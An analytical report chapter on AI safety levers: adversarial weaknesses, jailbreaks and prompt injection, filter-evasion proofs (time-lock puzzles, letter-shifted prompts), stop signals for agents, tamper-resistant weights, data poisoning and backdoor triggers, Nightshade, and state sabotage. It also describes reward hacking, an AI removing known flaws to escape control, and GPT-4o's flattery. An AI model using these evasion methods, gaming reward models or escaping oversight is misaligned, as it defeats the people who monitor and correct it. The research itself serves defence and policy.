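KataGo's weakness is an accidental misjudgement of certain positions. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) considers weaknesses in a system's general way of making decisions. Its "Achilles Heel hypothesis" is that even a superintelligent system could have lasting delusions that lead it to make obviously bad choices in certain contrived situations. A weakness qualifies if it can be introduced through design or training, persists, causes failures in rare situations, and does little harm in ordinary ones, and a good stop command would need much the same properties.

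In one of his examples, a program judges each option only by what choosing it would cause, a rule philosophers call causal decision theory. Someone who can predict the program, perhaps by running a copy of it, offers it a choice of two closed boxes. The predictor has put $3 in the box they expect the program to leave and a $1 charge in the box they expect it to take. The contents add up to $2 and the choice can no longer change them, so the program calculates that the better box must be worth at least $1 on average. It plays and loses a dollar. The same reasoning leads it to play again, so the predictor could gradually drain its resources.

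Casper surveys nine candidate weaknesses, and most of them work through bad bets like this one. He sees more direct potential for containment in three of them:

- A system might be indifferent to being switched off, and so have no reason to resist.
- It might believe that it lives in a simulation, and that the people running the simulation will end it if it misbehaves.
- It might reason about proofs in a way that lets an outsider manipulate it, for example by showing it a proof that it will take a certain action.

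He also gives good reasons for doubt. A system that learns about its weakness, perhaps from his paper, may be able to correct it, or could build a successor without it. A system's belief that it is in a simulation would tend to fade if nobody ever intervened. The betting games work only if the system follows their rules, and a powerful AI could take the money instead. Even if it followed the rules, a bribe might achieve the same thing more easily.

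The hypothesis is speculative, because Casper reasons about idealised agents and reports no experiments. He acknowledges that real systems may not follow any single decision theory. The KataGo example supports his general point that great skill and glaring errors can coexist, but it is not evidence that anyone could plant a lasting delusion of this kind in a capable model.

### What mathematicians have proved

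Experiments can reveal weaknesses only in the systems researchers test. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some tasks every possible classifier has adversarial examples. In its simplest proof, each input is a point on a sphere with many dimensions.

On an ordinary globe, the northern hemisphere covers half the surface. If you extend it past the equator by a tenth of the globe's radius, it covers 55%. In 1,001 dimensions, the same extension makes it cover at least

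$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-\frac{1000}{2} \times 0.1^2} \approx 99.6\%$$

Nearly every point on the sphere is therefore in the hemisphere or a short step away from it. Any other region that covers at least half the sphere grows at least as fast when extended. Suppose a classifier labels no more than half of all points "cat". The points with other labels cover at least half the sphere, so wherever the classifier draws the boundary, a short step from almost any point leads to one that it doesn't call a cat.

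The proof needs the real cats to be spread fairly evenly over the sphere. If they are up to 1,000 times as dense in some places as an even spread would make them, the formula multiplies the 0.4% of safe points by 1,000, and the guarantee disappears. Real photographs are far from evenly spread, and nobody knows exactly how they are distributed. Shafahi and colleagues therefore call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed". They also point out that attacks may exist but take too much computing to find. (A more recent proof by Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, uses similar geometry but covers networks with random weights, not trained ones.)

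The theorem might not apply to a classifier that answers "don't know" to most possible inputs. An attacker could still make it give that answer, which might be enough for someone who only wanted the system to stop, though it wouldn't help a criminal who wanted a particular wrong label.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result about text. They describe a language model as a blend of two writers, one that behaves well and one that behaves badly, with the bad writer having a small share α. Each sentence in a prompt is evidence about which of them is writing. If each sentence is r times as likely to come from the bad writer, then after n sentences

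$$\text{odds of bad behaviour} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times r^n$$

Suppose α is one in a million and r is 10. After six sentences the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1. Training can make α smaller, which forces the attacker to write a longer prompt, but some prompt will still bring out the behaviour unless α reaches zero. Under some further assumptions, starting the conversation with an instruction to behave well also only makes the required prompt longer.

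The theorem assumes that the two writers remain distinguishable sentence after sentence and that the prompt can be as long as necessary. Wolf and colleagues tested parts of the theory on LLaMA, a family of open-weight models, and used the method in their proof to write prompts that made the models misbehave.

Every useful agent sometimes stops, if only because it has finished a task. The theorem therefore suggests that for any such agent, some text would halt it, even if its operator had told it to ignore halt messages. But Wolf and colleagues considered a user who writes the prompt. A website owner can only add text to a page, and a model may have learned to treat such text as information with little bearing on how it should behave. The formula's r would then be close to 1, and the signal might have to be longer than an agent would read.

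### Can a model filter out its own stop signals?

An operator who expects stop signals will probably try to remove them before the agent reads them. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter much weaker than the model it protects can't always catch harmful prompts. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which hide a message that anyone can recover, but only after a long calculation.

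One such puzzle uses repeated squaring. For example, a solver might start with 2 and square it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33. The results are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16, which is the answer. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 is 3 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024, and the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 steps. Dividing 1,024 by 20 leaves 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. If the puzzle uses a number hundreds of digits long and a billion squarings, the maker can still finish almost at once, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

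In the proof, an attacker encodes a harmful instruction as a puzzle that looks like random digits. The attacker then uses these digits to make the arbitrary choices in an innocent prompt, such as which of several equally natural words comes next. The model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that must answer much sooner than the model cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

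The theorem shows that such models can exist, not that every model would unlock a hidden puzzle. But simpler disguises already work on real filters. Ball and colleagues tried 1,097 jailbreak prompts on Llama Guard 2, a filter with 8 billion parameters. The filter let through 34% of the prompts in plain English and 88% after the researchers shifted each letter three places along the alphabet.

Ball and colleagues' theorem limits an operator who puts a small filter that uses little computing power in front of a large agent. It does not limit a model that examines its own inputs, because the filter then has as much computing power as the agent. For example, an operator could have a disposable copy of the agent read each page first, and discard any page that makes the copy stop. This would roughly double the computation needed for reading.

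A website owner also couldn't use the puzzle trick on an ordinary agent, since the agent would have no reason to look for a puzzle. The trick is more promising as a way for a developer to disguise a planted stop command, because the developer can train or build the unlocking step into the model. The disguised command might even survive if a thief reworded every input. Ball and colleagues proved that if a hidden mark in text can survive certain kinds of editing, an instruction can be made to survive a filter that makes the same kinds of edits.

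### Are models getting harder to attack?

The proofs give little information about how much work it takes to find a weakness. That work has been increasing for some models, but size alone doesn't explain the increase. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, mostly on tasks that involved sorting text into categories. When the models judged film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest one nearly every time and one with 12 billion parameters less than 20% of the time. But in a test with spam, one model did worse than another a fiftieth of its size.

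Training the models to resist attacks helped, and larger models learned from fewer examples. But when attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained an advantage. This advantage shrank as the models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defenders of very large models could eventually have the advantage. The largest models they tested are small by the standards of 2026, so defenders may already have it against some attacks.

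Longer reasoning seems to help more consistently. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave two early OpenAI reasoning models more time to think. In one test, the model had to answer a question from a web page that also contained orders to output a particular word instead, which is close to a stop signal. In this and many other tests, attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, and in some the success rate approached zero.

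The main exception was requests where the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could look for loopholes. A stop signal might exploit the same ambiguity if it works by persuading an agent that its task is illegitimate, since legitimacy is often a matter of judgement. Extra reasoning may have other limits too. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that it adds most to models that are already robust. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that it makes models less robust if the attacker can see the reasoning. Website owners would rarely benefit from this, because they normally can't see a visiting agent's reasoning.

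Jailbreaks have also become harder to find, at least for the most dangerous subjects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. They still found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested.

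In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Xander Davies attributes the improvement to companies' effort and investment rather than to more capable models. One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harms. Much of the protection can come from classifiers separate from the model, so a stolen copy without them may be easier to attack.

The results from 2026 are similarly uneven. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than about $14,000. But the security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the UK AI Security Institute found universal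 jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising the requests in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successful attacks adapted to the model's answers.

Jailbreak resistance is an imperfect guide to whether a stop signal will work, because the signal has to make a model give up rather than cooperate. Training a model to refuse more reliably could even make Tracebit's context bombs more effective. Resistance to prompt injection is more relevant, and in Dziemian and colleagues' contest, only 0.5% of attacks on the most resistant model succeeded.

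Low figures like this can be misleading. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each one got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences try to keep a model's attention on its user's instructions, by marking the trusted text or repeating it at the end. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that learned from its failures succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also held a contest in which more than 500 people found successful attacks in every scenario they tried.

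Gradient-based attacks were less reliable than the other methods, which fits the failure of the optimised suffix in KILLBENCH. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, regardless of the resources needed.

This evidence is less encouraging for website owners than it seems. The attacker in these experiments studies a finished defence and then responds to it. With stop signals, the website owner has to publish first, so the operator of the harmful agent has the advantage of moving second.

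### Finding a weakness in time

An advanced model will probably still have weaknesses, but someone who wants to stop it has to find one that makes it stop, in time to prevent the harm. The ring attack on KataGo took 2,223 GPU-days of computing, which is about six years on one graphics chip, or just over two days on 1,000 chips if no time is lost coordinating them. Two days might be fast enough in some emergencies, but the adversary also needed a frozen copy of KataGo to practise on.

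An adversary trained to beat KataGo did much worse against programs it hadn't trained against. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. Those win rates are remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs, but far too low for a reliable off switch. Attacks also don't always carry over between versions of the same program. An adversary trained against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones, so a system that keeps learning could lose a weakness before people are ready to exploit it.

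A developer whose model has been stolen is in the best position, because they still have the same weights. They could test thousands of signals on a copy without any risk of alerting the thief, and could do this for every model before release. The thief could change the model by training it further, but may not know which weaknesses to remove. Someone facing an unknown agent, as Hugging Face was in July 2026, would have to guess which model it was running on.

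A capable AI could also look for its own flaws by attacking copies of itself and training on the results, much as Tseng and colleagues did with KataGo. Their experiment suggests that this might not remove every flaw, since KataGo was still vulnerable to rings after nine rounds of training. But to escape control, an AI would only need to remove the flaws that people had found.

### The price of keeping a model weak

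In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave rough odds on when researchers would solve robustness, meaning that nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It gave a 20% chance that this would happen before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that it would happen afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen. These are subjective guesses. If they are about right, the first very powerful systems will probably have exploitable weaknesses, but so will the systems people use to train and supervise them.

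Training can exploit such weaknesses without anyone intending it. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. The language model produces many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the reward model gives some kind of nonsense a high score, training will push the language model towards it. This is the same kind of search that finds adversarial examples, with the reward model as the target. Reward models do give high scores to some gibberish, so developers add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its earlier behaviour.

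FAR.AI considers the risk highest when a model's training depends directly on a vulnerable helper's score, and lower for tools that only inspect a finished model. But a company that has spent heavily on a model will probably respond to a failed inspection by adjusting the training and trying again. After enough attempts, the model may pass by exploiting a flaw in the tool.

Developers would find it hard to keep weaknesses in the models that might need stopping while keeping them out of reward models and monitors. They build these systems in similar ways, and an attack on one may work on another, as the ring attack worked on Go programs from several organisations. Customers would also want robust agents, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust.

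A vulnerable model is dangerous even when its own goals are good, because hostile states or other AI systems could trick it into doing harm. FAR.AI is most enthusiastic about training methods that would work even if some of the models involved were vulnerable. Such methods would let people leave weaknesses in place with less risk to the training.

A planted stop command would have fewer drawbacks than an accidental weakness. If the command worked only when signed with a secret key, the developer could make the model as robust as possible in every other way, and the reward model would not share the flaw. A stop signal on a website has no such key, so it depends on a weakness that anyone else can exploit too.

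## Can training be made to fail for forbidden uses?

Interference with training acts before a model gains a harmful ability, whereas stop commands and stop signals have to work during an emergency, on a model that can already do harm. Developers who release a model's weights have used interference to discourage people from retraining the model for crime. Artists have used it against companies that train on their pictures without permission, and some strategists expect states to use it against one another.

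### Simulating the attacker's retraining

Training a large model from scratch can cost many millions of dollars, while fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of new examples, can cost tens of dollars. A criminal who starts from an open-weight model therefore avoids most of the cost of building one. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed removing this advantage for selected tasks. They wanted a released model to be no more useful for a forbidden task than an untrained model with random weights, while staying useful for everything else.

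Their method rehearses the attack during training. A simulated attacker takes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on the forbidden task for a few steps. The training program measures how well the attacker did, goes back to the original weights, and adjusts them so that the same attack would have gone worse. It also keeps the model good at a permitted task, since otherwise the easiest solution would be to ruin the model completely. If θ stands for the released weights and θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack, the program looks for

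$$\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{permitted}}(\theta) - L_{\text{forbidden}}(\theta')$$

This training method keeps a model's loss low on the permitted task and high for an attacker who tries to train it for a forbidden one. It prepares the model for changes to its weights, whereas Mądry and colleagues' training prepared a model for changes to its input.

On yes-or-no tasks, a model that gets every answer wrong is as useful to an attacker as one that gets every answer right, because the attacker can reverse the answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker make that kind of correction before they scored it.

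They tested the method on BERT-tiny, a language model with only a few million parameters, using short professional biographies. The permitted task was to identify a person's profession. The forbidden task was to identify their gender, as a stand-in for software that a government might use to pick out a minority. The researchers changed all the pronouns to "they", because otherwise even a blank model could learn the forbidden task from ten examples. Attackers who tried 50 combinations of training settings did about as well with the protected model as with a blank one. An older method, which removes information about gender without rehearsing fine-tuning, made no difference once the attacker had retrained the model. Rehearsing 16 steps of fine-tuning protected the model against attackers who trained it for up to 1,000 steps.

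Retraining a "self-destructing" model for a forbidden task works badly. The name is slightly misleading, because nothing in the model breaks when someone misuses it. The developer has to know the forbidden task in advance and collect examples of it.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TAR, first scrambles the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, then runs 750 rounds of training against simulated attacks, most of them 64 steps long. When they trained the model to make the attacker's error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for only the first few steps of the attack, then came back down. Training the model to spread its probability as evenly as possible across the possible next words worked much better, and eventually impeded the simulated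 attack from start to finish.

The researchers then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, usually with 500 steps of fine-tuning. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but less sensitive material, where guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Score with no defence | Best earlier defence, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, before and after adding TAR |
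|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The attackers recovered little of the forbidden knowledge, but the model lost an average of 10.6 percentage points on general knowledge. This is poor selectivity, and a company would be reluctant to release a model with such a loss when its competitors' models don't have one. TAR did less to protect the model's refusals of harmful requests. After fine-tuning, jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time against the protected model and 73% of the time against the ordinary one. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was weaker against attacks that differed from those used in its training, such as attacks with unusual training settings.

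### What outside testers found

An attacker can choose a method after the developer has released the weights, so the rehearsed attacks are unlikely to include every method an attacker might use. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), inventors of such defences often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. In tests by other researchers, the best defences applied after a model's main training lasted only several hundred steps.

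The broadest of these tests is by Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*. They tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five with added defences, and searched for the most damaging settings in each case. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability, since a criminal has little use for a wrecked model. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests, the worst attack on each model reached at least 0.74. The model protected by TAR did a little better than the same model without it, with a worst score of about 0.76 instead of 0.88. But it scored only about 18% on the general test before anyone had attacked it, compared with 45% for the unprotected model. (Some of that loss came from ignoring the requested answer format.)

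Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, in which harmful examples made up 2% of the data and training lasted at most 64 steps. After Hossain and colleagues tuned one defence for this attack, the harm score on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under a full-strength attack, harm scores were 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence. The weak attack resembles an accident more than deliberate misuse, so a modest defence might still help when innocent fine-tuning erodes a model's refusals.

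A later method called SEAM comes closer to real self-destruction. It arranges the weights so that changes that improve the model at a harmful task also make it worse at ordinary ones. An attacker who persists should end up with a model that does nothing well. But *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that safeguards of this kind can fail without any retraining, because the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

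Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make that fine-tuning burdensome. A modest burden may deter someone with little money or skill, but it would hardly hinder a state or a well-funded gang.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

Since retraining mostly recovers knowledge a model already has, a developer might do better never to teach the model that knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They filtered the training data to remove documents about the aspects of biology most relevant to weapons, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

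Filtering the data took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A program searched each document for words from a list of specialist terms, and more than 90% of the documents contained too few to need further checking. The strictest version of the filter removed all the others. A gentler version passed some of them to a small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, and kept those the model classified as harmless.

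The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what the earlier defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those defences but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the attacker's main difficulty would be getting good training material. The research dataset they used for the attack and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the dataset leaves out the most dangerous information. This obstacle will shrink if AI makes specialist material cheaper to produce.

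They also tried poisoning the training data by adding biology documents that another model had rewritten to contain false information. They expected this to make the dangerous knowledge harder to restore, but it gave no clear benefit over filtering. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the test, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped the models guess.

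A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their models a relevant scientific abstract, the models answered questions about it well. An agent with a search tool can look up much of what the filter removed. Adding a defence that disrupts the model's handling of the subject helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

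Filtering also seems to prevent some harms better than others. It works on precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. It has done less to stop models from writing abusive text, which requires no special knowledge. Hacking is a harder case than biology because the same knowledge helps people write and defend software.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried it anyway. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. Moonshot therefore gave up only about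 a sixth of the improvement in hacking that it would otherwise have released:

$$\frac{90.5 - 81}{90.5 - 33.3} = \frac{9.5}{57.2} \approx 17\%$$

The overlap between hacking and ordinary programming probably explains some of this. Moonshot also built the new model by training Kimi K3 further, so the new model may have kept much of what K3 had already learned. A criminal who found the released version too weak could switch to another model. According to Moonshot, an open-weight competitor from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test.

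More precise filters may help. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens from the training data, instead of whole documents, reduced the unwanted ability more for the same loss of useful knowledge. The method became more effective as the models grew, but the largest models tested had only around 7 billion parameters. The researchers warn that the trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

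### Pictures that teach the wrong lesson

Unlike developers, illustrators can't filter or protect a model that someone else trains on their pictures, but they do control the pictures. *Nightshade* (2023) introduced a free tool, made at the University of Chicago, that lets artists alter images so that a model trained on them learns false associations.

An image generator learns from pictures with captions. It typically starts by converting each picture's pixels into a shorter list of numbers that captures the picture's main features. Suppose an artist wants to spoil the word "dog". Nightshade takes a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, and searches for small changes to the dog picture's pixels that make its list of numbers resemble the cat's. This is the same kind of search that produces an adversarial example, and it limits how noticeable the changes can be to a person. The caption still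 says "dog" and people still see a dog, but the model learns to connect the word with the features of a cat. With enough of these pictures in its training data, it draws a cat when someone asks for a dog.

Fewer than 100 pictures altered by Nightshade could spoil how Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open-weight image generator, draws a single subject. So few are enough because even a huge training set may contain relatively few pictures of any one subject, and because Nightshade makes each altered picture push the model strongly in the same direction. The damage spread to related words, and attacking many subjects at once could make the model bad at drawing anything.

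The tool's makers hoped to make using unlicensed pictures risky enough that companies would negotiate with artists and pay for a licence. They did not expect to shut image generators down. The plan can work only if cleaning the pictures costs more than licensing them.

LightShed, which Foerster and colleagues published in 2025, makes it easier to clean altered pictures. Because Nightshade is free, anyone can run it on ordinary pictures to make many pairs of originals and altered copies. Foerster and colleagues used such pairs to train a neural network that takes in a picture and outputs only the alteration. If the output is nearly blank, the picture is probably clean. Otherwise, LightShed subtracts the alteration and recovers something close to the original. LightShed recognised nearly every picture treated with Nightshade.

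If a company only detects altered pictures and discards them, many artists get what they want, because the company no longer trains on those pictures. Removing the alteration does far more damage to the scheme, because the company can then use the picture as if the artist had done nothing. Artists also share a weakness with website owners who publish a stop signal, since they have to release their pictures first. A company can keep its copies until someone invents a way to clean them, so a better version of Nightshade would protect only new work.

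### What 250 documents can and can't do

Text is vulnerable to poisoning too. The 250-document experiment by Souly and colleagues, a collaboration between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, planted a trigger that made models write gibberish. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control some fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The training sets in the experiment ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. If 250 documents were enough for the smallest and the percentage had to stay the same, the largest would have needed about

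$$250 \times \frac{260}{6} \approx 10{,}800 \text{ documents}$$

In fact, 250 were enough for both. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned models during fine-tuning.

Planting a stop command otherwise takes the developer's cooperation, but an outsider can easily publish 250 web pages. In principle, a regulator or an activist could publish the documents and wait for a company to collect them. But the researchers put their documents straight into the training data, so they did not have to get them past the filters that companies use to remove duplicates and low-quality text. Documents that break into gibberish are an obvious target for such filters.

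The result may not hold for the leading models of 2026 either, since Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment. Companies also give their models long further training before release, which could weaken the backdoor. And producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, so 250 documents may not be enough to make a model halt an agent's work safely or refuse only one kind of request.

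Such documents also would not do what Nightshade's users want, because a company that used a person's writing without permission would notice no loss of quality unless someone supplied the trigger.

### Sabotage between states

Governments have more resources than illustrators and stronger reasons to interfere. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that rival powers will not let one another build a vastly more capable AI. A rival that lost control of it would put everyone's survival at risk, and one that kept control could use it to dominate everyone else, so other states would have a reason to disable the project first.

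They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each side holds back because it expects sabotage if it goes too far. The three see MAIM more as a description of where the great powers already stand than as a new policy, because they think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

Poisoning is among the least overt of the available measures. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions insiders who tamper with training data or weights, and hackers who degrade a training run so that the finished model performs poorly. Overt cyberattacks are the next step in escalation, and physical attacks on data centres are the last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also includes model poisoning among these measures, and gives historical precedents such as the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the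 Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. Those attacks were meant to delay weapons programmes and did not depend on the other side learning of the sabotage and changing its mind.

Poisoning is an awkward deterrent because a rival must know about a threat to be deterred by it. A state that announces it has poisoned a rival's data gives the rival a reason to search for the poison and remove it. If the state keeps quiet, the rival may blame a disappointing model on bad luck or bad engineering and try again.

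The saboteur also has to know what is happening inside a secret project. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it. Poisoning requires a lot of visibility. An intelligence agency can look for a data centre in satellite photographs, but it would need someone inside the project, or access to its computers, to find out whether a few hundred documents had survived the filters. It might not learn whether the poison had worked until the model was finished, when it could be too late to try something else.

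If the victim discovers the poison, it has to work out who put it there. Documents on the open web could come from almost anyone, including a criminal, an activist or a third country hoping to start a quarrel. The players in RAND's exercise wanted quick attribution, which a covert poisoner would try to prevent. A government that guesses wrong could retaliate against an innocent country.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also warns that covert sabotage may stop being feasible as AI improves surveillance and computer security. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, states could only threaten missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. The scheme therefore becomes more dangerous if poisoning and hacking stop working, because they give governments an option short of war.

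Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate some of these objections. To reduce the danger of escalation, they propose that states make clear to one another in advance how their responses would escalate, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. To aid detection, they recommend espionage and, where rivals can agree on it, inspections that distinguish threatening projects from ordinary ones. These are reasonable answers for cyberattacks on power supplies or strikes on buildings, where both sides can see what happened, but they do little for poisoning. Inspectors who could examine a rival's training data closely enough to see whether poison had worked could probably also tell whether the project was dangerous, and their governments would then have less need to poison it.

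Even successful poisoning might only delay training. A developer that traces the damage can return to an earlier saved version of the model, remove the bad data and resume. The delay could still help if governments used it to negotiate.

### Copies that already exist

All these methods depend on someone training a model in the future. A model that is already running does not learn from poisoned pages unless someone trains it on them. Tamper-resistant weights hinder people who want to change a model, but not people who use it as it is. Filtering the data for a developer's next release does not change the copies of the last release that people have already downloaded.

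Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI was able to restore the previous version because it controlled the computers the model ran on. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

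## Can attacks show when a model should be restricted?

OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because people had found that it flattered users. Testers who attack a model before its release try to find such faults while the developer can still fix the model, limit who may use it or keep it private. Their attacks only produce evidence, which must then convince someone with the power to restrict the model.

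A jailbreak that works once in 50 attempts is too unreliable to use as an off switch, but it shows a developer that criminals who keep trying will get past the model's safeguards.

### From an attack to a decision

Before attacks can show that a model should be restricted, someone has to define the harm. OpenAI does this for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous abilities that rates models as High or Critical. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when told only the broad goal. OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, when its models were far below this level. The early date matters because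 a company that sets a threshold after seeing the results can choose one that its product doesn't cross.

A model may need restricting if it can do serious harm and its safeguards are easy to beat, so a developer needs to test for both. Testers need a copy with the safeguards switched off to find out what the model could do for a criminal who had got past them, and one with the safeguards on to find out whether a criminal could get past them.

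The testers attack the model and measure how often they succeed, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra, the model later sold as GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. Suppose a criminal could keep rewording one request, with an independent 8.5% chance of success each time. The chance of at least one success in 20 tries would be

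$$1 - 0.915^{20} \approx 83\%$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may fail however often someone repeats them. But a criminal needs only one success, so the average refusal rate can make a model look safer than it is.

Comparing the results with the threshold takes judgement, because OpenAI's definition doesn't say how many systems count as "many". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but its training data might have described some of those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, where it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI concluded from these tests that Astra was Critical.

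Evaluators can disagree with a company about such a judgement even when they share much of its evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

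### What the rules require after a test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. Providers must document this testing, which is meant to identify and reduce systemic risks, and must evaluate the models with up-to-date methods. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

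Article 55 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a score at which a provider has to hold a model back, and it lets providers test their own models. Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, promise to set their own risk limits in advance and not to proceed with a model that exceeds them. They also promise to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. The Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

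Under a company's framework, a bad result usually leads to extra safeguards, and the company can still release the model once it considers them sufficient. OpenAI requires stronger protection for a model rated Critical, both during development and before release. It announced Astra's Critical rating on 1 September 2026 and released the model two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

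### What the tests of 2026 led to

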